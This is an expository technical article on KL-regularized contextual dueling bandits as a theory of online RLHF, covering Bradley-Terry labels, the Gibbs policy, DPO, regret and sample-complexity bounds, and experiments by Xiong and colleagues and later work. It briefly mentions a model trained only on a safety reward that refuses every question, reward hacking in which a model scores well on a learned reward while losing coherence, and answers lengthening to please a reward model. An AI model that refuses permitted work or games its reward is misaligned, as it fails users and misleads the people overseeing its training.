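# KL-Regularized Contextual Dueling Bandits as a Theory of Online RLHF

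## Prompts, responses, comparisons and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training, while in online RLHF they keep collecting them during training, on new answers from the partly trained model.

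A KL-regularized contextual dueling bandit is a mathematical model of online RLHF. It reduces training to a repeated game in which a prompt arrives, the learner shows two responses, and a label records which one is preferred. The learner is also penalized for moving away from the model it started with, as measured by KL divergence. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first theoretical analysis of this game. Theorists have since used the game to work out how many comparisons a learner needs and which responses it should show.

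### Bandits, contexts and duels

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly and gets only partial feedback. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several arms, pulls one at a time and observes a noisy payout for that arm only. The gambler has to divide the pulls between arms that have paid well and less-tried arms that might pay better. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information about the situation, called the context, before choosing an arm, and the best arm can depend on it. The learner therefore wants a policy, a rule that picks an arm for each context.

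Dueling bandits weaken the feedback. The learner picks two arms and observes only which one won, without seeing a reward for either. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys these problems and motivates them by the many applications in which nobody can put a number on the quality of an option. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added context. Its running example is web search, where an engine can mix two candidate rankings of the same documents and infer from the user's behavior which one the user preferred.

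When a contextual dueling bandit is used to model language model training, the context is a prompt x, and the theory assumes that prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution. An action a is a whole response, from its first token (a word or piece of a word) to its last. The policy pi is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. In each round the learner samples two responses, a1 and a2, and receives a label y, equal to 1 if a1 wins and 0 if a2 wins. Because the next prompt does not depend on the previous response, the theory does not need to model the long sequences of states and actions found in general reinforcement learning. This setup does not cover conversations in which the user's second message reacts to the model's first reply.

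This bandit problem is unusual in its number of arms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, there are about 10^470 possible responses, so a learner cannot try them all and has to generalize from the few it has tried. The usual assumption, called realizability, is that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. In the simplest class, each prompt-response pair has a list of d numerical features, phi(x, a), and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the corresponding linear policies include a language model whose weights are all frozen except those of the last layer.

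### From rewards to labels

A label says which response won and nothing about by how much. To learn a reward from labels, the theory needs a rule that connects the two, and most of the literature uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, a), and

P(a1 beats a2) = exp(r(x, a1)) / [exp(r(x, a1)) + exp(r(x, a2))] = sigma(r(x, a1) - r(x, a2)),

where sigma(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73.1% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

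The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood: among the functions in its class it picks the one under which the labels seen so far were most probable. In symbols, it maximizes the sum over all comparisons of

y log sigma(r(x, a1) - r(x, a2)) + (1 - y) log sigma(r(x, a2) - r(x, a1)).

Only differences between rewards for the same prompt enter this sum. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no win probability, so that constant can't be learned from any number of labels. The labels do contain information about the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward pushes win probabilities away from 1/2.

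Most of the theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1. Under Bradley-Terry, this means that no response ever beats another with probability above 0.731. Stronger preferences need a wider range of rewards, but large reward gaps are harder to estimate because the logistic curve flattens away from zero. A lopsided pair produces nearly the same label every time, which reveals little about the exact size of the gap. Xiong and colleagues capture this effect with a constant, gamma = 1/(2 + exp(-B) + exp(B)), where B limits the size of the reward weights. Their error bounds grow as gamma shrinks. Bradley-Terry also rules out cycles, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A separate line of work allows cycles by dropping the reward altogether.

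### The penalty

Developers do not want a learner to return the highest-scoring response to each prompt, even if it knows the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for a KL penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a model that maximizes only a "safety reward", which tends to refuse every question.

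The reference policy, pi_ref, is the fixed starting model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The KL divergence from a policy pi to the reference policy is the average, over responses drawn from pi, of log(pi(a | x) / pi_ref(a | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as pi puts probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The regularized value of a policy is its expected reward minus the penalty:

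J(pi) = E[r(x, a)] - beta KL(pi || pi_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from pi, and the KL term is likewise an average over prompts. The KL coefficient beta sets the strength of the penalty. Writers call this direction of the divergence "reverse" KL, because the averaging uses the trained policy's own responses.

The penalty serves a slightly different purpose in theory than in practice, where it is largely a safeguard against errors in the learned reward. J uses the true reward, which has no such errors, and includes the penalty as part of the goal itself. A theorem that guarantees a high J therefore guarantees a good compromise between reward and closeness to the starting model, but not the highest attainable reward.

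### The best policy, and the cost of missing it

The maximizer of J has a closed form, and the few lines that produce it also give the most useful identity in the subject. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as a sum over responses, the value is

J(pi) = sum over a of pi(a) [r(a) - beta log(pi(a) / pi_ref(a))].

The reward r(a) equals beta log exp(r(a)/beta), so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

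J(pi) = -beta times the sum over a of pi(a) log( pi(a) / [pi_ref(a) exp(r(a)/beta)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution. Its values are positive, but they add up to some number Z rather than to 1. Dividing by Z repairs that and defines the Gibbs policy,

pi_opt(a) = pi_ref(a) exp(r(a)/beta) / Z,

and the value becomes

J(pi) = beta log Z - beta KL(pi || pi_opt).

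The first term does not depend on pi. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when pi equals pi_opt. So the Gibbs policy is the unique best policy, its value is beta log Z, and every other policy falls short by exactly

J(pi_opt) - J(pi) = beta KL(pi || pi_opt).

With many prompts, the same equation holds after averaging over them.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the Gibbs policy along these lines. A year earlier, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had concluded that maximizing J and minimizing the divergence to the Gibbs policy are the same task. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the identity as a lemma and credits a more general version to earlier work by Brendan O'Donoghue. The identity also follows from a lemma of Xiong and colleagues on policies computed from an estimated reward, when the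 estimate equals the truth. It is exact, even for large errors, and holds for any policy that gives only responses the reference policy could also give. A theorist can therefore bound a loss in value by bounding the divergence between two distributions.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it gives the worst response most often. With beta = 0.5, the factors exp(r/beta) are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy: 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Its KL-regularized value is 0.5 log 2.793, or about 0.514.

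The table compares it with other policies, including the optimal ones for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 at any beta |
| Optimal at beta = 5 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.381 | 0.003 | 0.365 |
| Optimal at beta = 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.675 | 0.323 | 0.514 |
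| Optimal at beta = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.548 | 0.840 |
| Always response 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.609 | 0.195 at beta = 0.5; 0.839 at beta = 0.1 |

At beta = 0.5, always giving the best response, response 3, is worse than not training at all, with a value of 0.195 against 0.350 for the reference policy. The identity gives the same shortfall from the optimum without recomputing rewards. The divergence from "always response 3" to the optimal policy is -log 0.529 = 0.637, and multiplying it by beta gives 0.318, which equals 0.514 minus 0.195 up to rounding. At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the third response 99% of the time, and always giving it lowers the value by only 0.001.

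The labels in this example are noisy. The third response beats the first with probability sigma(1) = 0.731, so the first wins about 27 in 100 comparisons between them despite having the lowest possible reward. Neighbouring responses are even harder to tell apart, because the better one wins with probability sigma(0.5) = 0.622.

A weak penalty does no harm in the example because the rewards are the true ones, but it can when the reward is estimated. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) explains that too large a beta keeps the trained model so close to the starting one that training achieves little, while too small a beta can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well on the learned reward but loses coherence or goes off topic.

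### A best policy that stays random

Every optimal policy in the table gives some probability to every response. This holds in general, and bounded rewards limit how far each probability can move from its value under the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each factor exp(r/beta) lies between 1 and exp(1/beta), and so does their weighted average Z. The ratio of the Gibbs policy to the reference policy therefore stays between exp(-1/beta) and exp(1/beta) for every response. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this fact in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. It gives an initial bound on coverage, meaning how well data drawn from one policy informs the learner about another. The bound weakens as beta falls, with the upper limit rising from about 7.4 at beta = 0.5 to about 22,000 at beta = 0.1.

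Earlier theory had no KL penalty, so it had no such limit. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, trace the theory of RLHF from dueling bandits through a series of papers, from 2020 on, that extended preference feedback to reinforcement learning, first with small finite sets of states and later with general classes of functions. In those papers the goal is to maximize reward alone, so for each prompt some single response is always at least as good as any mixture. The best policy is then deterministic, and its ratio to another policy can be infinite. (Dudík and colleagues did work with a randomized solution, for preferences that may run in cycles.) A deterministic optimum is a poor description of a language model, which is supposed to give varied answers. Without the penalty, a learner who is slightly wrong about which response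 is best may also never show the right one again, whereas a Gibbs policy keeps sampling every response, though some very rarely.

### Counting mistakes and counting comparisons

Theorists judge a learner by its regularized regret or its sample complexity. Regularized regret is the sum over T rounds of the gap J(pi_opt) - J(pi_t), where pi_t is the policy used in round t. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons the learner needs before it can output a policy whose value is within epsilon of the best. Regret increases when the learner uses poor policies along the way, whereas sample complexity counts every comparison equally, however bad the responses in it were.

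Each round of a dueling bandit involves two choices, so regret can count the shortfall of one or both. The common definition, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues set out, averages the shortfall of both arms, so a round adds no regret only if the learner compares the best arm with itself. Analyses with the KL penalty usually count only one choice. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws the first response from the learned policy and the second from the reference policy, and only the learned policy enters the regret. Xiong and colleagues likewise count only the policy of a "main agent" and use a second agent, the "enhancer", to make the comparison informative.

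In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, the reference policy falls 0.164 short of the optimum. If regret were averaged over both responses, an algorithm that always drew its second response from the reference policy would incur regret of at least 0.082 in every round, however good its first policy became. A bound on one-sided regret applies to the policy that a developer might deploy and does not measure the quality of the second responses, which make up half of what labellers read.

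Averaging turns a regret bound into a sample complexity bound, as Zhao and colleagues show in a short lemma. Suppose the regret after T rounds is at most c log T. A policy picked at random from the T policies then has an expected shortfall of at most c log T / T, which drops below epsilon once T is roughly c/epsilon, up to a logarithmic factor. (Averaging the T policies into one does at least as well, because J is concave in the policy.) If the regret instead grows like c times the square root of T, T must be about (c/epsilon)^2. With c = 1 and epsilon = 0.01, that is about 650 rounds for logarithmic regret and 10,000 for square-root regret. With epsilon = 0.001, it is about 9,100 and 1,000,000. These counts assume one comparison per round; an algorithm that collects m comparisons per round needs m times as many labels.

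### A policy as its own reward model

Computing the Gibbs policy from an estimated reward requires dividing by Z, a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Xiong and colleagues set this difficulty aside in their theorems by assuming a policy-improvement oracle, which computes the Gibbs policy of any reward exactly.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids Z by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

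r(x, a) = beta log(pi_opt(a | x) / pi_ref(a | x)) + beta log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

P(a1 beats a2) = sigma( beta log(pi_opt(a1 | x) / pi_ref(a1 | x)) - beta log(pi_opt(a2 | x) / pi_ref(a2 | x)) ).

The right-hand side contains only policies. DPO substitutes the model being trained for pi_opt and adjusts its weights to maximize the probability of the observed labels. This requires no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. The model's implicit reward is beta log(pi(a | x) / pi_ref(a | x)).

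In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are about -0.514, -0.014 and 0.486. These are the true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, each lowered by beta log Z = 0.514. The gap between the third and the first is still 1, so the win probability is still 0.731. Rafailov and colleagues prove in general that two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward can be shifted in this way to become the implicit reward of some policy. A theorem about learning rewards can therefore often be turned into a theorem about learning policies directly.

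This algebra does not determine which responses to compare. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, ideally drawn from the reference policy, but the same loss can also be applied to new pairs added during training.

### How often new data can surprise the learner

Most of the regret bounds also include the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all its past comparisons can still be wrong about the next one. This depends on how flexible the learner's class of reward functions is.

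To define it, take two reward functions in the class and ask how far apart their predictions can be on a new comparison, relative to how far apart they were on the old ones. In the Bradley-Terry version that Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use, a function's prediction for a pair is the reward gap r(x, a1) - r(x, a2). The uncertainty U of a new pair is the largest possible value of

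(disagreement on the new pair) / square root of (lambda + sum of squared disagreements on past pairs),

where lambda is a small positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. If U is small, any two functions that agree on the past must nearly agree on the new pair, and the data already settle it. The eluder dimension is the largest total that the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, can reach over T rounds, for the worst possible sequence of prompts and responses.

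When rewards are linear, each comparison has a direction z = phi(x, a1) - phi(x, a2), the difference between the two responses' features. The matrix Sigma = lambda I + (sum of z z^T over past comparisons) records how much the learner has explored each direction, and U is at most the square root of z^T Sigma^(-1) z. The learner can cope with 10^470 arms because uncertainty is low in any direction it has explored often, even if the particular prompt and responses are new.

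Suppose, for example, that there are d = 10 perpendicular directions of length 1, and that lambda = 1. After n comparisons along one direction, the squared uncertainty there is 1/(1 + n). If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly across the directions, the squared uncertainties summed over all rounds come to 10 (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1000), or about 75. In general, this total is about d times a logarithm of the number of rounds. Xiong and colleagues quote a related bound on the number of rounds with high uncertainty. With lambda = 1 and directions no longer than 1, the uncertainty exceeds 0.5 in at most about 23d rounds, however long training lasts.

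Neither figure depends on the number of responses, but both depend on the features being right, because the learner chooses only among weighted sums of them. Wang and colleagues note that the eluder dimension can be large for richer function classes.

### Notation

Papers define eta in two ways, and the difference is easy to miss. Xiong and colleagues multiply the KL divergence by eta, so their eta is beta. Zhao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues divide the divergence by eta, so their eta is 1/beta. A large eta therefore means a strong penalty in the first paper and a weak one in the other three. Confusing the two definitions can cause huge errors. When beta = 0.1, for example, exp(eta) is about 1.1 under the first definition and 22,000 under the second.

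The meaning of beta also varies between papers. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) multiplies the divergence by 1/beta, the inverse of the usual meaning, and Xiong and colleagues use beta for the weight on an uncertainty term. They also call the starting model pi_0 and use pi_ref for a comparison policy, which is usually the same model. The letter y stands for a label in most of the bandit papers, but for a response in those of Rafailov and colleagues and Foster and colleagues. Here beta always multiplies the KL divergence, so a larger beta means a stronger penalty, and every bound follows this convention whatever letter its source uses.

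## 2022 to 2023: Collecting comparisons in rounds, and the first analysis with the penalty

Developers ran online RLHF in rounds because labels from people arrive slowly and retraining a language model is expensive. They were doing this more than a year before anyone had analysed online RLHF with the KL penalty. Anthropic described its procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers compared answers from the newest models. The researchers mixed these comparisons with the older ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, trained new policies against those reward models, and then repeated the process. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta typically ran a round about once a week, in Meta's case while developing its Llama 2 models.

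Collecting comparisons in rounds addresses a weakness of fitting the reward model only once. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that such a model is trained only on the starting model's answers, most of which are mediocre, so its scores become unreliable for the better answers that training produces. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that fresh data helped. Their final reward model scored the answers collected online above those from earlier models. They also compared a policy trained in rounds with one from an earlier, static run, but the online policy had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh labels. They also worried that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, which would make each new round of data less diverse.

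Meta mixed old and new data on a larger scale. Xiong and colleagues report that Llama 2 started from about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, which Meta kept in the training mixture throughout while collecting about 1.4 million new ones. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that neither company has fully released its data and training details, so outsiders cannot check how much the new comparisons contributed.

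### Two policies per round

Xiong and colleagues turned this practice into a protocol with T rounds of m comparisons each. The learner may begin with logged data, meaning comparisons collected beforehand. In each round it chooses two policies using all the data so far, draws m prompts, samples one response to each prompt from each policy, and gets m labels. Both policies stay fixed until the round ends. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), which uses the same protocol, justifies the large batches on the grounds that updating a language model takes a lot of compute.

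One of the two policies, the main agent, is the learner's current best guess. It is the Gibbs policy of a reward that the learner fits to all its comparisons by maximum likelihood. The other policy, the enhancer, does not count towards the result, so the designer can choose it purely to make the comparison informative.

If the logged data are diverse enough, the enhancer can simply be the reference policy. Otherwise, it should be the policy about which the learner is most uncertain relative to the main agent. With linear rewards, the uncertainty U is the square root of z^T Sigma^(-1) z, as for a single pair of responses, except that z is now the difference between the average features of the candidate policy's responses and the main agent's, and U is an average over prompts. The enhancer maximizes U among the policies that satisfy

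beta KL(candidate || main agent) <= w U,

where w limits how far the fitted reward weights can be from the true ones. Xiong and colleagues read the left side as the cost of moving away from the main agent and the right side as the information gained. The main agent itself always satisfies the condition, since both sides are then zero. As the data accumulate and U shrinks, the condition pulls the enhancer towards the main agent.

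The limit works because, with high probability, the optimal policy satisfies it. The main agent is the best policy for the estimated reward, and its regularized value under that estimate exceeds the optimal policy's by exactly beta KL(pi_opt || main agent). Under the true reward, the optimal policy is at least as good as the main agent, so this margin can be no larger than the error in the estimate, which is at most w U. The enhancer is therefore at least as uncertain, relative to the main agent, as the optimal policy is. Comparing the main agent with the enhancer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the optimal policy, even though that policy is unknown.

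### How many comparisons the theorems require

For the exploring version, Xiong and colleagues prove that with batches of size

m = d/(gamma^2 epsilon^2)

and about d log d rounds, at least one of the main agents comes within epsilon of the best regularized value. The total is about d^2/(gamma^2 epsilon^2) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem needs no logged data. It does not identify the good round, so the algorithm picks the final policy with a validation set.

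The constant gamma is the slope of the logistic function at a reward gap of B, the limit on the size of the reward weights. The slope is 0.197 at B = 1 and 0.045 at B = 3. The factor 1/gamma^2, which reflects the difficulty of learning from lopsided comparisons, therefore rises from about 26 at B = 1 to about 490 at B = 3.

In the proof, a larger batch makes the fitted reward more accurate, and d/(gamma^2 epsilon^2) comparisons reduce its error to about epsilon. Each round lets the learner explore roughly one more direction, however large the batch, because the learner chooses both policies before seeing any of the batch's labels. After about d log d rounds, the enhancer's uncertainty must have been low in at least one of them.

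If d = 10, B = 1 and epsilon = 0.1, the learner needs about 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons, or 930,000 in total, ignoring the constants that the theorem leaves out. With d = 100, it needs about 650 rounds of 259,000, or 168 million in total, more than a hundred times what Meta collected for Llama 2. At one round a week, that would take over twelve years. Halving epsilon quadruples the batch size but doesn't change the number of rounds.

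The hybrid version, in which the enhancer is the reference policy, has a different guarantee. The shortfall is at most about the square root of d/(gamma^2 m), plus a term for coverage. That term measures how uncertain the learner still is, given the logged and fresh data together, about the reward gap between the optimal policy and the reference policy. When the logged and fresh comparisons are about equal in number, as they were for Llama 2, the total comes to about

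(d^2 + d C^2)/(gamma^2 epsilon^2),

where C is the uncertainty about this gap after the logged data alone, multiplied by the square root of the number of fresh comparisons. Diverse logged data make C small.

This bound is conservative because its last step ignores what the fresh data add to coverage. Xiong and colleagues expect them to add a lot, since the main agent's comparisons with the reference policy come closer to measuring the gap that matters as the agent improves. Even so, the hybrid algorithm's total number of comparisons is never below the exploring algorithm's. In these theorems, good logged data let the learner skip the difficult search for an uncertain enhancer but do not reduce the number of comparisons.

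Xiong and colleagues also analyse the case of m = 1, where the learner updates after every label. The main agent's regularized regret then grows at most like d/gamma times the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for the average regret of both policies, because the KL limit keeps the enhancer close to the main agent.

### Where the proof drops the penalty

None of these comparison counts contains beta. They match the rate for an ordinary linear bandit, in which the learner maximizes reward with no penalty. The reason is in a few lines of the proof.

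Write theta for the fitted reward weights, theta_true for the true ones, and phi(pi) for the average features of a policy's responses. For the main agent pi_t, the proof starts from the exact equation

J(pi_opt) - J(pi_t) = (theta - theta_true) . (phi(pi_t) - phi(pi_opt)) - beta KL(pi_opt || pi_t).

It then bounds the product by the error in the weights times the uncertainty about the two policies. Given the batch size, the error is about epsilon, and the uncertainty is at most a constant in at least one round. The KL term stays unchanged in every later line. It can only lower the right-hand side, so the final step can drop it, leaving a shortfall of about epsilon.

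In the three-response example with beta = 0.5, suppose the learner has no data and estimates every reward as zero, so that the main agent is the reference policy. The product is then 0.675 - 0.350 = 0.325, and the KL term is 0.5 times 0.323, or 0.161. Subtracting the KL term from the product gives the true shortfall, 0.164, so dropping the term roughly doubles the bound.

A factor of two does not change the rate. The analysis loses more by treating the second factor as a constant. The main agent and the optimal policy are both Gibbs policies, so when their reward weights are close, their average features are also close. Both factors then shrink together, so the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error in the weights. Proofs from late 2024 onwards use this to reduce the number of comparisons required. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, writing that earlier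 analyses of the KL penalty, including this one, either reduce to the traditional setting or rely on strong coverage assumptions.

### Fresh comparisons with the same label budget

In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues compared the hybrid version with offline training, using the same number of labels for each. They trained Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a small open model, on prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, supplied every label in place of human judges. They set beta = 0.1.

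Offline DPO trained on 77,000 logged comparisons. The hybrid learner began with 25,000 of them and collected 52,000 new ones over its three rounds. In the second and third rounds, it followed the theorem by comparing responses from its current model with responses from the initial model. It used DPO in place of the policy-improvement oracle. In each round, it restarted training from the initial model on all the data collected so far.

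Two other methods used no new labels from UltraRM. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) fits its own reward model to the logged comparisons, generates new responses, filters them so that they resemble samples from the Gibbs policy, and runs DPO on labels it produces itself. Multi-step RSO approaches the Gibbs policy in stages, lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1, because going directly to 0.1 means discarding most of the candidate responses.

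| Method | Labels from UltraRM | Reward on HH-RLHF prompts | Win rate against DPO | GPT-4 score against DPO | Reward on UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | logged | 0.27 | - | - | -0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 77,000 logged | 2.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| RSO | 77,000 logged | 2.25 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 logged | 2.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 2.41 |
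| Hybrid | 25,000 logged, 52,000 fresh | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 2.46 |

UltraRM computed the rewards and the win rates. The GPT-4 scores come from 100 prompts and count a tie as half a win. On those prompts, the hybrid model beat DPO 42 times, lost 13 times and tied 45 times. UltraFeedback, a separate set of prompts, tests whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar prompts. The paper gives inconsistent GPT-4 results for the hybrid model on these prompts, with a score of 0.59 in one place and counts that imply 0.52 in another.

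The hybrid model clearly beat offline DPO with the same number of labels, even though Xiong and colleagues had helped the DPO baseline by selecting its best checkpoint with UltraRM. But multi-step RSO achieved 0.44 of the 0.52 improvement in reward without any new labels, so much of the benefit may come from training on newly generated responses, whoever labels them. Longer answers may also have helped, since reward models often score them higher. The hybrid model's average answer length rose from 161 to 263 over the three rounds, compared with 241 for DPO.

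A second experiment used Zephyr-SFT-beta, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 200,000 ChatGPT-generated dialogues. It also ran for three rounds with UltraRM as the labeller, but added an exploring enhancer. Xiong and colleagues evaluated the final model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The model won 30.49% of the comparisons, or 24.17% after a correction for answer length, well ahead of offline DPO. The corrected figure rose to 34.79% when the researchers also used a stronger reward model and better prompts, so that number does not measure the effect of online collection alone.

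### Enhancers that developers can compute

The exploring enhancer in the theorem depends on U, but nobody has a formula for U for a neural network, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic paired models from different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. For the Zephyr run, Xiong and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with n = 8, in which the main agent writes eight responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

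All three methods produce pairs that differ more than two ordinary samples would, but none of them searches for the most uncertain policy. Best-of-n selects a response with a high estimated reward, so it will miss a good kind of answer that the reward model wrongly scores low. The enhancer in the theorem would be more likely to choose that kind of answer for as long as the data left its reward uncertain. Varying the temperature or using older checkpoints adds variety without accounting for what the labels already show.

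The substitutes also don't adjust to the changing KL limit. The divergence of a best-of-n policy from the main agent is at most log n - (n - 1)/n, which is 1.20 for n = 8. With beta = 0.1, the KL penalty in the enhancer's condition is then at most 0.12. The theorem allows a penalty of 0.12 only while w U is at least 0.12. As data accumulate, w U shrinks, but developers usually keep n fixed. The guarantee of d^2/(gamma^2 epsilon^2) comparisons therefore does not cover these enhancers, even if they work well in practice.

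### Saving fresh labels with logged ones

In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose and colleagues (2024) criticized the 2023 analysis for assuming that logged data cover the optimal policy and for not showing how much a hybrid learner gains over a purely online or offline one. Each round, their algorithm collects one new comparison, mixes in a sample of logged comparisons, and updates the policy with the DPO loss plus a term that encourages exploration.

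In the linear case, their bound on the shortfall after T fresh comparisons is proportional to

square root of (d d_hyb / T),

where d_hyb is the number of feature directions that the logged data leave almost unexplored. It is at most d. If the logged data cover 90 of 100 directions, d_hyb is 10 and the learner needs a tenth as many fresh comparisons as it would with d_hyb = 100. The logged responses do not have to be good ones. Poor answers can still show how the reward depends on a feature that good answers share.

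Bose and colleagues also prove that a purely online or purely offline learner can face a shortfall of at least about d divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. They therefore call hybrid learning provably better whenever d_hyb is well below d, but this claim has limits. Their upper bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, while the lower bounds hold only for some choice of beta, so they do not rule out faster learning at a fixed penalty. Also, because d_hyb depends on an average over the logged comparisons, it reflects which directions they cover but not how many comparisons there are.

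Bose and colleagues tested the hybrid learner in a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features. Starting from 500 logged comparisons, it accumulated regret more slowly than the online baselines. They did not test it on a language model.

### How many rounds are enough

Theory since 2023 has also reduced the number of rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler procedure with no enhancer. Both responses come from the current policy, and each round runs DPO on the newest batch. The first batch gives a rough idea of which responses are good. The updated policy produces more of them, so the next batch is more informative.

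Their policies have the form pi_ref exp(theta . phi), normalized, so theta equals the reward weights divided by beta. Let R limit the size of theta, and let C now measure how badly samples from a policy up to R away from the optimum can cover the optimal policy. To bring the error in theta below epsilon, an offline learner needs about C/epsilon^2 comparisons in the worst case. The on-policy learner needs about log(R/epsilon) rounds, each with a batch as large as the greater of C and R^2/epsilon^2. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and epsilon = 0.1, that is a million comparisons offline against five rounds of 10,000, leaving out constants and factors of d. (This epsilon is not the one in the 2023 theorems. An error of epsilon in theta costs at most beta epsilon^2 in regularized value.)

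The size of the first batch depends on C, which can grow exponentially with R, and R grows as beta falls. With a weak penalty, even one adequate batch may therefore be too large to collect. The exploring algorithm of 2023 does not depend on C but needs about d log d rounds. Kim and colleagues show that two rounds can be enough, also without dependence on C, if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of prompts and responses chosen to minimize the worst prediction error. However, finding that set requires optimizing over all responses to every prompt, which is not feasible for a language model.

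Experiments also suggest that the policy generating responses need not be updated at every training step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated responses. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO scored 39.4%, updating the copy at every step scored 62.8%, and updating it every ten steps scored 61.1%. On 500 maths problems, updating every hundred steps gave 58.9% correct, against 58.7% for updating at every step and 53.7% offline. For general instructions, however, training with an interval of a hundred steps was too unstable. A reward model or an answer checker supplied the labels in these experiments, so new ones were easy to get. Frequent rounds are harder to arrange with human labellers. They can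 also require too much computation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes periodic RLHF, which restarts training after each block of new data, and reports that shorter blocks work better but soon become impractical to compute.

A schedule must also specify which model the penalty measures distance from. Xiong and colleagues always use the original reference policy. If the learner resets the reference to its latest policy after every round, the factors exp(r/beta) multiply, and after K rounds the result is the Gibbs policy for a coefficient of beta/K. In the three-response example, five such rounds at beta = 0.5 give the optimal policy for beta = 0.1, which chooses the third response 99% of the time instead of 53%. Kim and colleagues warn that with enough rounds the policy collapses onto a single response. But Lanchantin and colleagues found that on maths problems a fixed reference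 model raised the risk of extremely short answers, so they sometimes updated it. Training with a changing reference no longer maximizes J for the original reference policy.

### Training on stale responses

In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so neither has to wait. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2025) applied this to RLHF. *AsyncOPD* (2026) describes their method as training the learner on earlier samples while the generator produces new ones. The learner therefore always trains on slightly outdated responses.

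In the bandit model, comparisons from older policies are less informative but not misleading. Under Bradley-Terry, a label depends on the prompt and the two responses, not on which policy generated them, so maximum likelihood can use old and new comparisons alike. The same holds for DPO. The 2023 theorems already allow considerable delay because the policies stay fixed for a whole batch, which is 26,000 comparisons in the example with d = 10.

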